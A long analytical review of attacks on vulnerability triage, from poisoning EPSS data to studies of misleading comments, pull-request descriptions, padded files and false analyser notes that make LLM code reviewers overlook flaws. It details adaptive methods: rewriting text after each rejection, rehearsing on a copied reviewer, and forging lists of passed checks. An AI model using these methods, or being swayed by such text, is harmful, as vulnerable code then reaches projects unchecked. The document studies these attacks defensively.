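Version 3's data included 4,049 CVEs with exploit code on GitHub. To halve the proportion of them that attackers exploit, someone would need convincing fake exploit code for roughly another 4,000 CVEs that stay unexploited. This would also affect thousands of scores, and the developers might notice that a feature had become less useful.

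Poisoning the data would also be slow to have an effect. FIRST says it expects to update the model at least twice a year, but version 3 came out in March 2023, version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026. The daily files that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, from March 2025 to the end of April 2026, all carry the same model identifier. Anyone who poisoned the data just after version 4 came out would probably have waited more than a year for any effect.

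Attackers could also poison the data by faking attacks on honeypots. The model's developers can't distinguish malicious attempts from those made by researchers or security companies, although Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers and companies make only a small share of the attempts. Fake attempts would tend to raise scores for the CVEs involved and others like them. To erase evidence of real attempts, attackers would have to tamper with the partners' sensors or records.

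The idea of poisoning an exploit predictor is older than EPSS. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (Sabottke et al., 2015) used Twitter data to predict which vulnerabilities attackers would exploit. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) studied evasion and poisoning attacks on machine-learning models more generally. The EPSS paper (Jacobs et al.) cites both and calls the potential impact of such attacks "well understood". That claim has some basis, since Octavian Suciu co-wrote all three papers.

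However, neither study could have tested the daily EPSS scores, because FIRST did not publish them until January 2021. An attack on a predictor built around Twitter is also weak evidence about a model that combines many sources and has probably dropped Twitter.

### Low scores without an attacker

Public scores are often wrong or contradictory even when nobody has tampered with them, so a low score on an exploited vulnerability is very weak evidence of tampering.

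*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that recommends how urgently to act) and the Exploitability Index (a research tool that predicts exploitation from the text of CVE records). Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems.

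This result exaggerates the disagreement between CVSS and EPSS. To calculate kappa, the researchers divided each scale into ten equal bands and checked whether the two scores fell in the same band. Nearly all EPSS scores are close to zero, while CVSS scores tend to be high, so the bands would rarely match even if both systems ranked the vulnerabilities identically. When the researchers compared the rankings directly, they found a weak to moderate correlation.

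The systems also measure different things, so they should sometimes disagree, but a team's choice of system largely determines what it fixes. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores from 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. Each list had 1,919 CVEs, and only 268 were on both.

They then checked which CVEs CISA added to the KEV catalogue over the following 180 days. A second group covered CVEs published in the first quarter of 2026.

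| | March–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

More than half of the later KEV entries were on neither list. (The comparison excludes CVEs that were already in KEV after 30 days, which may have been easier to spot.) The flaw an attacker wants to keep open might therefore already rank too low for a team with limited time.

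Koscinski and colleagues similarly found that fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities they studied reached an EPSS score of 50% before CISA added them to KEV. A 50% cut-off is high, though. FIRST estimates that it catches only around 45% of exploited vulnerabilities, and a team can choose a much lower one.

With CVSS, a flaw's place in the queue can depend on the rule for breaking ties. So many CVEs score 9.8 that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the first CVSS list by publication date, earliest first. This rule was reasonable and set in advance, but it is unrelated to risk. In the 2026 group, the places ran out among CVEs published on 11 February. One vulnerability that CISA later added to KEV also scored 9.8 but missed the list because its record appeared on 11 March.

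Missing data has a similar effect. Thirty days after publication, 6,750 of the 38,368 CVEs in the 2025 comparison (18%) had no score in the CVSS versions Martinuz and Ceravolo used, compared with 8% in early 2026. Most of the available scores came from bodies other than the National Vulnerability Database. When the researchers left those scores out, the number of CVEs on the CVSS list that were later added to KEV fell from five to one in 2025, and from four to none in 2026. The outside scores were useful, even though some come from vendors with an interest in a lower rating.

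CVE-2025-68613 shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in scores. A week after its publication in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 3.5%. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had supplied its own CVSS score of 8.8, which Martinuz and Ceravolo's method uses over outside scores, and the CVE had dropped off the CVSS list. Its EPSS score had by then risen to 63.8%. CISA added the CVE to KEV on 11 March 2026.

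Analysts often reach different CVSS scores from the same facts, and EPSS scores are supposed to rise as new information appears. A suspicious auditor could still read the fall in CVSS from 9.9 to 8.8 as an attempt to hide the flaw, or the jump in EPSS as the result of planted false signals, but no evidence supports either reading.

Ikar recommends that organisations investigate any significant change in an EPSS score. That could catch a crude attempt to raise a score, although they would also have to investigate genuine jumps like this one. It's less useful against an attacker who stops a score from rising, because there is no change to investigate.

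### Supplier statements that a product is "not affected"

Customers also rely on suppliers to tell them whether a CVE matters for a particular product. Suppose an accounting application includes a library with a critical vulnerability but never calls the vulnerable function. Scanners recognise the library's version and report the CVE at every company that uses the application. The supplier can answer all of them at once with a machine-readable VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which marks the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

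A correct VEX statement saves every customer the same investigation. But if customers' tools automatically close findings marked "not affected", a false statement makes all of those customers wrongly dismiss the vulnerability. A false VEX statement could therefore do more damage than a false score, and the attacker would need to change only one document.

Honest mistakes can cause this too. The supplier might have checked a different build of the product, or a later version might start calling the vulnerable function while the old statement stays in circulation. A supplier might also claim "not affected" too readily, because that spares it the work of releasing a fix.

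A digital signature can show that a statement came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it, but the statement can still be false. Customers can reduce this risk by applying the statement only to the exact versions it lists and asking for the supplier's reasons. They can also lower the finding's priority instead of closing it.

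## Can misleading text or large files hide a real vulnerability from a language model?

Anyone who submits code can make false claims in its comments or in the change description, and a language model reviewing the code often can't verify them. In a test of eight models, misleading comments made almost no difference to how many flaws the models found, but nobody revised the comments to make them more effective. When researchers acting as attackers rewrote their text after each rejection, two widely used review tools accepted 32 of 33 changes that brought back known vulnerabilities. Very large files may also hide harmful code from a model, although the main study of this didn't isolate the effect of file size.

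### Comments written once

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested how code comments affect whether language models find vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and made several versions of each program that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and another had comments meant to talk a reviewer out of reporting the flaw, for example by claiming that someone had already checked the code. Eight models searched the programs for vulnerabilities, and software counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw.

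The study's 9,366 primary evaluations cover eight kinds of comment and up to three sets of instructions, but the main result compares only two answers per program, one for the bare code and one for the code with misleading comments. That gives about 100 pairs for most models. In the table, "lost" flaws are those the model found only in the bare code, and "gained" flaws are those it found only with the misleading comments.

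| Model | Found in bare code | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 12 | 17 |

Across all eight models, there were 48 losses and 53 gains. No single model's change was statistically significant. Thornton calculates that the test would almost certainly have detected a ten-point rise in a commercial model's miss rate, but that a five-point rise would have fallen just short of significance. The last three models' answers changed much more often, so the test could have missed even larger effects on them.

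Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of misleading comment on the first 30 programs, and they worked no better. They seemed to improve detection at first, mostly because those 30 programs happened to be easy. None was in Java, the hardest of the three languages for the models, and three of the commercial models had found every flaw without the comments. Most of the improvement disappeared when Thornton compared the same programs with and without the comments.

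The main reason not to rely too heavily on this result is that the programs are synthetic, typically 15 to 60 lines long, and each contains a single flaw that a static analysis tool can also detect. A model reading 40 lines has little else to report, whereas a real file has many more places to look and more code that might make the flaw harmless. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have looked both accurate and robust.

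The keyword scoring might also hide some of the comments' effect, because an answer that named the flaw only to dismiss it could count as a detection. Thornton argues that any scoring error cancels out because the same keywords apply to both versions, but only the commented version contains a false claim for the model to repeat. In an audit of the more elaborate comments, one of 14 answers merely echoed the comment, but that sample is too small to show whether the scoring hides an effect.

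Thornton deliberately excluded adaptive attackers, so nobody rewrote comments that failed to mislead the models. Three of the five commercial models missed an authorisation flaw in one of the Java programs only when the program carried the misleading comment. An attacker needs to hide only one flaw and could search for a comment that hides it, so this result matters even though it looks like noise in an average over 100 programs.

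### Telling a model that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a model's verdict changes if its instructions say the code is secure. They took 250 pairs of real files, each with a version containing a known CVE and the version that fixed it, and discarded three unusable vulnerable files. Half of the files had more than 700 lines, and the typical fix changed only about five.

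Six models judged each file under five framings. One was neutral, and the other four described the file as flawed, possibly flawed, possibly secure or secure. The table compares the neutral framing with the one that described the file as secure.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, told secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
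| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

For the four older models at the top, detection of vulnerable files fell by between 16 and 93 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had initially flagged 68.4% of the files, so its drop of 60 points means it lost 88% of its detections. The milder claim that a file might be secure cut detection by 54 points for Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two for each of the other four.

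The largest drops look less like lost skill in light of the last two columns. With neutral instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost every file, whether or not it contained the CVE. When the instructions said the files were secure, it cleared almost every file. Neither behavior would be much use for triage.

The researchers checked 240 of the flags on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to real, unrelated bugs. But even when models flagged a vulnerable file, they often gave the wrong reason. Under neutral instructions, Opus 4.5 was the only model whose explanations were wrong less than half the time.

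Outsiders normally can't edit a model's instructions, so this experiment measures a weakness rather than an attack. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead tested text that a contributor can supply. They simulated a tool that reviews code changes and gave eight models vulnerable C and C++ functions from a standard dataset of 435. They accompanied each function with a false author, a list of checks that the code had supposedly passed, and a reminder that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms. They did not tune this text to any model, and they counted only flaws that the model had flagged when shown the function without it.

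Together, the three additions reversed 15.8% of correct verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.1% for GPT-5.2, 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 75% and 97% for each of the five open models. Against Sonnet 4.6, the reminder about false alarms, which made no claim about the code, reversed more correct verdicts alone (33.0%) than in combination with the other two additions.

These models also struggled to tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones. In the study's main experiments, half of all the functions were vulnerable, and only about half of the functions the models flagged were. Shahriar and colleagues found that surrounding text changed how readily a model reported flaws without making it better at recognising them. Some of the correct verdicts that the attack reversed were therefore probably lucky guesses.

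### Revising the text after each rejection

Alexopoulos and colleagues then attacked two tools that open-source projects use to review code changes automatically. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which a project can set up to comment on every proposed change. CodeRabbit is a commercial code-review service. The researchers chose 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 projects that use one of these tools and prepared a change that undid the fix for each one.

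The setting favoured the defender in one respect, because the tools could search the project's files and history, where the original fix might reveal what the change was doing. All the tests ran on private copies, so no vulnerable code reached a real project.

With a neutral description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. The researchers then tried fixed templates that made false claims, such as that an expert had written the code. In 264 tests, the templates produced one new acceptance, which didn't recur in any of five repeat reviews. Some of the claims aroused suspicion. For example, Claude Code accepted one change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description made a claim that the code contradicted.

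A language model then wrote a description for each change, arguing that it was necessary and safe. If the tool rejected the change, the model rewrote the description to answer the tool's objections and submitted it again, up to ten times.

| Text submitted with the change | Claude Code accepted | CodeRabbit accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First tailored description | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
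| After up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Code accepted every change within four revisions. CodeRabbit took more revisions, even though its reviews gave the attacking model more information by revealing which checks it had run. It never accepted one change, which used a function that runs text as code, and it flagged that function every time. When the researchers removed all the submitted text, the tools accepted only the four changes they had accepted with a neutral description, so the text had caused the other acceptances.

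An attacker might also succeed just by trying many times, since a model's answers vary. To test this, the researchers resubmitted the neutral version, which the tools accepted in only 18 of 290 repeat reviews. For each of the 17 changes that the tools had accepted only after revision, the researchers also generated ten new descriptions without showing the attacking model any objections. The tools accepted at least one description for seven of the 17, but none of those descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. More attempts can therefore explain some of the success. Answering the objections seems to explain the rest, and it made the acceptances more reliable.

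Even so, 32 out of 33 overstates how often a single submission would succeed. The attack stopped as soon as a tool accepted the change, so some of those acceptances were partly luck. When the researchers resubmitted the accepted versions, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. An attacker who rehearsed on a private copy and then submitted each change once could still expect about 23 acceptances, and could probably resubmit some of the others.

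An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026 with Mitropoulos as first author, reported success rates of 35% against GitHub Copilot and 88% against Claude Code. The later version drops Copilot, and its results replace those figures.

Comments in source code can also mislead a model when an attacker adapts them. The July 2026 study *ALIBI* reports that an adaptive attacker reversed more than 90% of correct verdicts on each of four detectors, far more than a simple fixed comment did.

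An attacker who can copy a project's AI reviewer can inexpensively test an attack on the copy before submitting it. Many open-source projects publish the settings of their review tools, and attempts in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues cost less than $2 each on average. The project's maintainers see only the final version and don't learn how many earlier ones failed.

A company's private triage system is harder to copy. An outsider may not know which model it uses, what instructions it follows or why it rejected a submission. They could test their text on a similar system before trying it on the real one. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested each description on the tool it was written for, so their results don't show how often this would work. An insider who can see the verdicts and resubmit would be closer to the attacker in the study.

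The researchers didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, but they expect people would find them suspicious. If a person also has to approve the change, or other security checks run on it, misleading the model defeats only one of several safeguards.

### Large files

Cloudflare (2026) has found attackers using this kind of text. The company lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its global network. In March 2026, its threat researchers noticed people uploading scripts for disguising internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare caught this script during routine analysis, then tested how well such notices work.

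The researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points in the code, and asked seven unnamed models whether each version was malicious. The test took 18,400 calls. (Seven models and the 23 reported versions of each script would make only 16,100; the total would fit eight models.)

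Cloudflare found that detection varied with the share of the file that the comments took up. The models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, but only 53.3% of versions in which comments made up less than 1% of the file. Detection rose to 77.0% when the share was between 1% and 10%, and to about 98% or more when it was above 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments can make a model more likely to judge a script harmless, but that a large number of them exposes the attack.

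The breakdown by file size suggests a different explanation for most of that pattern.

| File size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 20 added comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Suppose 20 comments add 10 KB of text. They would make up 17% of a file that started at 50 KB, but only about 0.25% of a 4 MB file. The group with less than 1% comments must therefore contain a disproportionate number of large files, and the models missed the vulnerability in most large files even without added comments. If half the results in that group came from files over 3 MB and the comments had no effect, detection would be about 54%.

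On average, adding 20 comments made no difference. The overall detection rate, weighting each row by its number of scripts, was 66.8% without added comments and 66.9% with 20. The comments did seem to affect one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, but the rate rose slightly for four of the other six. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models had higher detection rates than on the original scripts.

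At that volume, some models also stopped giving answers in the required format. Cloudflare excluded these malformed answers from its figures for comment share. A real system has to handle them, and if it treats a missing verdict as harmless, the attacker succeeds without persuading the model.

File size seems to matter more than comments. For files over 3 MB, the detection rate ranged from about 12% to 18%, depending on how many comments the researchers had added. But they compared different scripts of different sizes instead of enlarging the same script, so the large ones may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. For example, many bundled a small amount of malicious code with large, legitimate software libraries.

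The researchers also shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. Every file over 3 MB was too long for every model, so the malicious lines may sometimes have been in the part they cut. Cloudflare says that models also missed malicious code in files that did fit, but the models still caught about 70% of the scripts between 1 MB and 3 MB.

The model with the smallest limit flagged 90% of the original scripts, more than any other, which complicates both explanations. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were under 3 MB, so it must have flagged many of the largest ones after reading only a small part of them. Reading less harmless code may have helped. The model may also tend to label any script malicious, which the study can't rule out because it included no harmless scripts.

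To isolate the effect of size, researchers could take one malicious script that models reliably detect and add harmless library code in stages, keeping the malicious part within the limit. They would also need harmless files of the same sizes to count false alarms.

Deciding whether a script is malicious partly means judging its purpose, so a statement of purpose is relevant evidence, even if it's false. Deciding whether code has a vulnerability is different, because a flaw such as SQL injection is there whatever the programmer intended. Size may also matter less in triage than in an open-ended search, because a finding usually names a file and line, so software can give the model just the relevant code. Size could still matter if judging the finding means following data through many files.

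### Why the results differ

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how models treat evidence from other software, contrasts Thornton's result with those of the attacks that worked. Adaptation explains part of the difference. In the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, fixed templates failed but revised text succeeded against the same tools and flaws. Thornton never gave the attacker a second attempt, so the Thornton and Alexopoulos studies don't contradict each other on this point.

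Adaptation can't explain why Thornton's results differ from those of Shahriar and colleagues, because both studies used fixed text. They also tested three of the same models. Converting Thornton's counts of lost flaws to attack success rates shows how far apart the results are.

| Model | Attack success rate, Thornton | Attack success rate, Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 33% |
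| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 97% |

The two studies' results probably differ partly because they tested different code. Thornton used short programs with a single flaw, while Shahriar and colleagues used functions from an established dataset. Shahriar and colleagues found that surrounding text generally had 1.3 to 2 times as much influence on flaws that require reasoning about what the program does as on flaws with a recognisable pattern. If Thornton's programs mostly contained easily recognised flaws, the models would have had less need to rely on the comments. The added text also differed in content and position, and the studies scored answers differently, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

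Most of Thornton's 17% for Llama 3.3 looks like ordinary variation between answers, since the model stopped detecting 12 flaws but started detecting 11 others. The 15.8% that Shahriar and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is similar and could also include a good deal of such variation. Their 97% for Llama 3.3 is far too high to be explained this way.

The choice of denominator barely changes the attack success rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues report. Their 32 successes include four changes that the tools also accepted with a neutral description. Without those four, the attack reversed 28 of 29 correct rejections, which is still 97%. Cloudflare's percentages instead measure the share of all malicious scripts detected, so a fall from 67.3% to 53.3% is a 14-point drop in detection, not a 14% attack success rate.

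The models in these attacks had to find the problem themselves or to approve or reject a change, and none had to decide whether an existing finding was real. A triage model has an advantage because a scanner has already pointed to the suspicious code. But it must also decide whether there is a good reason to dismiss the finding, and misleading text is written to supply one. The results may therefore overstate or understate the danger to triage, and only a test on real findings would show which.

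Most of the evidence also comes from models that their developers have since replaced. The newest models that Thornton and Shahriar and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the studies in this section covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026. Cloudflare didn't name the models it used, so outsiders can't tell which of its results still apply.

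Newer models may well be harder to mislead with a bare claim that code is safe. That claim lowered Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate by only seven points, compared with 93 for GPT-4o-mini. But Alexopoulos and colleagues report that the review tools they attacked used Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and those tools still accepted nearly every change once the attacker could respond to their objections. A new model's resistance to fixed text is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who can test and refine the attack against it.

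## Does a triage model check the evidence that other tools give it?

Models check some kinds of evidence much more than others. In *Trusting the Tool*, a preprint from October 2026, Liu and Gao gave language models notes from a static analysis tool and falsified some of them. When a vulnerable function came with a false note that it contained the safety check it lacked, some models' detection rates were up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. False notes that a check was missing did no measurable harm, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

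### Why models receive other tools' output

A triage model usually works from another tool's output, and much of that output is wrong. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, ran CodeQL on 120 Java projects and report that 95.66% of its 865 alerts were false. According to *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), false alarms are a key reason developers distrust such tools. Teams therefore have good reason to let a model sort the alerts first.

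Tools can also supply facts that help settle a finding, for example that a number never exceeds a limit. The SQL injection finding described earlier was harmless because the code converted the user's ID to an integer before the query. If a tool reports this conversion on a path that doesn't include it, it gives a false assurance, which is an incorrect statement that a protection exists. A false alarm is the opposite error, where the tool reports that the conversion is missing although the code performs it.

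If a triage model accepts another tool's false report that code is safe, it will probably dismiss a real flaw. An attacker hiding a flaw would want to cause this error rather than a false alarm, which wastes someone's time on harmless code. The attacker might tamper with the tool, write code that the tool is known to analyze incorrectly, or add text that looks like the tool's output.

### Six sets of notes for the same code

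Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset. Each pair is a function with a known vulnerability and its fixed version. They tested eleven model configurations (a model together with its reasoning setting) from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. The models made 16,572 audits in total, each a judgement of whether one function was vulnerable.

The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array or freeing memory, it lists the checks that always happen first and anything the function fails to guarantee. They then showed the models the same functions with different notes. The main results come from 187 of the pairs (374 functions), though the researchers could write most kinds of note for only some of them.

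| Notes shown | Versions | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 374 |
| All true notes | Both | 374 |
| True notes about operations affected by the fix | Both | 189 |
| True notes raising concerns about other operations | Both | 183 |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable | 83 |
| False alarm that the added check is missing | Fixed | 97 |

One function, from the multimedia toolkit GPAC, used a number to select an item from a list without first checking that the number wasn't negative. The false assurance was that line 12 made this check, but line 12 only returned an error code. A model could therefore disprove the assurance by reading that line.

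The main comparison is between false notes and true notes about the same operations. Any note draws the model's attention to a particular part of the code, which may help even if the note is wrong. Comparing false notes with no notes would not have separated this effect from the effect of the false statement.

The comparison has a weakness, though. On a vulnerable function, the true note often warns that the check is missing, so replacing it with a false assurance removes a correct warning as well as adding a false statement. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed another set of notes that left out the warning and put nothing in its place.

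### False assurances and false alarms

True notes barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the two DeepSeek configurations tested this way, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Showing only the notes on operations affected by the fix raised it by six and four points, but these gains weren't statistically significant either.

One reason may be that the models could already read the code well enough. In a preliminary test, a DeepSeek model made 337 statements about the structure of short Python programs, and none was wrong. In another, on 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, it judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it got only five or six pairs right because it judged more functions safe.

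The table shows how false notes affected the first four configurations. "Found" is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, and "cleared" is the share of fixed functions that it judged safe.

| Model | Found, true notes | Found, false assurance | Cleared, true notes | Cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
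| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

Only the 11-point fall for deepseek-chat was statistically significant. The 14-point fall for deepseek-v4-pro comes from only 29 functions. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 19 points in both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 in Qwen3.7-flash and 13 in Qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they significantly improved it in two.

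It's unclear how much of the drop in detection came from relying on the false statement. Deepseek-chat's detection rate was about six points lower without any notes than with true notes about the relevant operations. If that gap also holds for the 83 functions with false assurances, losing the correct warning could explain about half of the 11-point drop. The researchers didn't test the seven newer models without notes, so it's unknown whether those models detect fewer vulnerabilities with a false assurance than with no notes at all.

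The size of the effect also varied between samples. On two further sets of functions, deepseek-chat's detection fell by nine and six points, but neither fall was significant. Qwen-plus, which had seemed immune at first, lost 11 points on a later set. When the researchers pooled the results for each model, detection fell significantly for both, by eight points. They hadn't planned to pool the results, but eight points is probably a better estimate for each model than its first result.

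### A measure that takes direction into account

Accuracy can make a model look more resistant than it is. A model that flags nearly every function will find most vulnerabilities with or without a false assurance in the notes. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards what it stated, again compared with true notes about the same operations.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

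| Verdict | With true notes | With false notes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions judged safe | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | +0.15 |
| Fixed functions judged vulnerable | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | −0.05 |

The false assurances moved 15% of verdicts towards "safe", as an attacker would want. The false alarms backfired, and the model flagged slightly fewer fixed functions than before. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, or 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20. It would be zero if the model had followed both kinds of false note equally, and a positive value means that false assurances had more influence.

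For the seven newer models, the mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The asymmetry was positive for six of them. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions regardless of what the notes contained.

This number combines two effects. False assurances moved the newer models' verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) More than a third of the asymmetry came from false alarms backfiring, which wouldn't help an attacker hide a flaw. In the first four configurations, the mean asymmetry was +0.13, but false assurances contributed only 0.03 of it.

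The measure also doesn't fully correct for how often a model already flags functions. If a model flags 95 of 100 fixed functions, false alarms can raise that share by at most 0.05, while false assurances could change far more of its verdicts to "safe". This could exaggerate the asymmetry for models that flag almost everything, but it wouldn't explain why false alarms made some models flag less.

### Failing to look

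The models' written answers may explain why the two errors had different effects. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat's answers disputed 80% of the notes that raised false alarms but only 28% of those that gave false assurances. For Kimi K3, the figures were 61% and 24%. Qwen-plus's answers disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance makes it more likely to move on to other code. People can make a similar mistake, called automation bias, with automated advice.

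Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to disprove, since the model has to establish that something is absent. To test this, the researchers had deepseek-chat check each claim against the code in a separate verification step, which they also tested as a defence. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that the model could often have caught the false assurances but didn't check them.

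Difficulty probably still had some effect. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about the function in 48 of the fixed versions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. The researchers ran this check on only one model.

In the same check, Deepseek-chat also refuted 45% of the true concerns, compared with 2% of the true assurances, which is more worrying for triage. Some of its apparent skill at spotting false alarms may therefore have been a general tendency to reject alarms. A true concern in this study isn't always a vulnerability, because another function may provide the missing protection. But triage consists of judging alarms, and a model that rejects correct warnings this often could dismiss real findings even without an attacker.

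### How far the results apply

The models judged each function on its own. The functions in the main set had at most 150 lines, and the flaws were of types that can appear within one function, such as reading past the end of an array. A real triage model may be able to read other files, which could help it disprove a false assurance or expose it to more misleading material. As in the studies of misleading text, the models also had to search for vulnerabilities rather than judge an existing finding.

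The researchers invented the false notes, and real tools make different mistakes. Liu and Gao argue that real errors may be harder to disprove, so the effect could be larger in practice. But they also told the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code". This may have encouraged the models to trust the notes, and a more cautious description might have produced a smaller effect. The wording can't easily explain the asymmetry, since the models were given the same sentence with the false alarms.

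Nine of the eleven configurations ran with reasoning turned off, and none used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results therefore provide little evidence about those companies' models or about systems that spend longer on each finding.

Liu and Gao registered their prediction about the seven newer models only internally. Before running the models, they wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files that would reveal later changes. They didn't publish any of this until they had collected the data, and no outside party confirmed the earlier date, so readers have to take their word for the order of events. They do report a defence that failed when they repeated the test, which makes selective reporting seem less likely.

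### Earlier verdicts as evidence

A triage model may also be given an earlier verdict on the code. Such a verdict is harder to check than a note about line 12 because it comes without a reason. Shahriar and colleagues tested the influence of these verdicts by telling eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function safe or vulnerable. They also tested the forged list of passed security checks on its own in the simulated attack described earlier.

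| Model | Extra vulnerabilities found when told "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | Previously found vulnerabilities hidden by forged checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 points | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 points | 53% |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 points | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9 points | 43% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +28 points | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 points | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 points | 10% |
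| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 points | 6% |

Most models followed the earlier verdict, but GPT-5.2 found fewer vulnerabilities when told that the code was vulnerable. Telling it that the code was safe made almost no difference. In five of the models that followed the verdict, describing the code as "marked safe" lowered detection by an average of 11 points compared with a neutral prompt, while saying that it had passed its checks lowered detection by only four.

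Giving an earlier verdict some weight can be reasonable, especially if a competent analyst reached it. But Shahriar and colleagues found that the verdict only made models more or less willing to flag code. If the models had used it to decide where to look harder, they should have become better at separating vulnerable from fixed code. Liu and Gao's results qualify this conclusion, because a uniform change in willingness would have produced an asymmetry of about zero. Models may treat a specific claim that they can check differently from a bare verdict.

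### How one wrong dismissal could spread

Some systems also learn from earlier decisions. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes one that stores the alerts developers mark as false and uses them to retrain its filter. This adapts the filter to each project, but Lin didn't test what happens when the developers are wrong or one of them is malicious.

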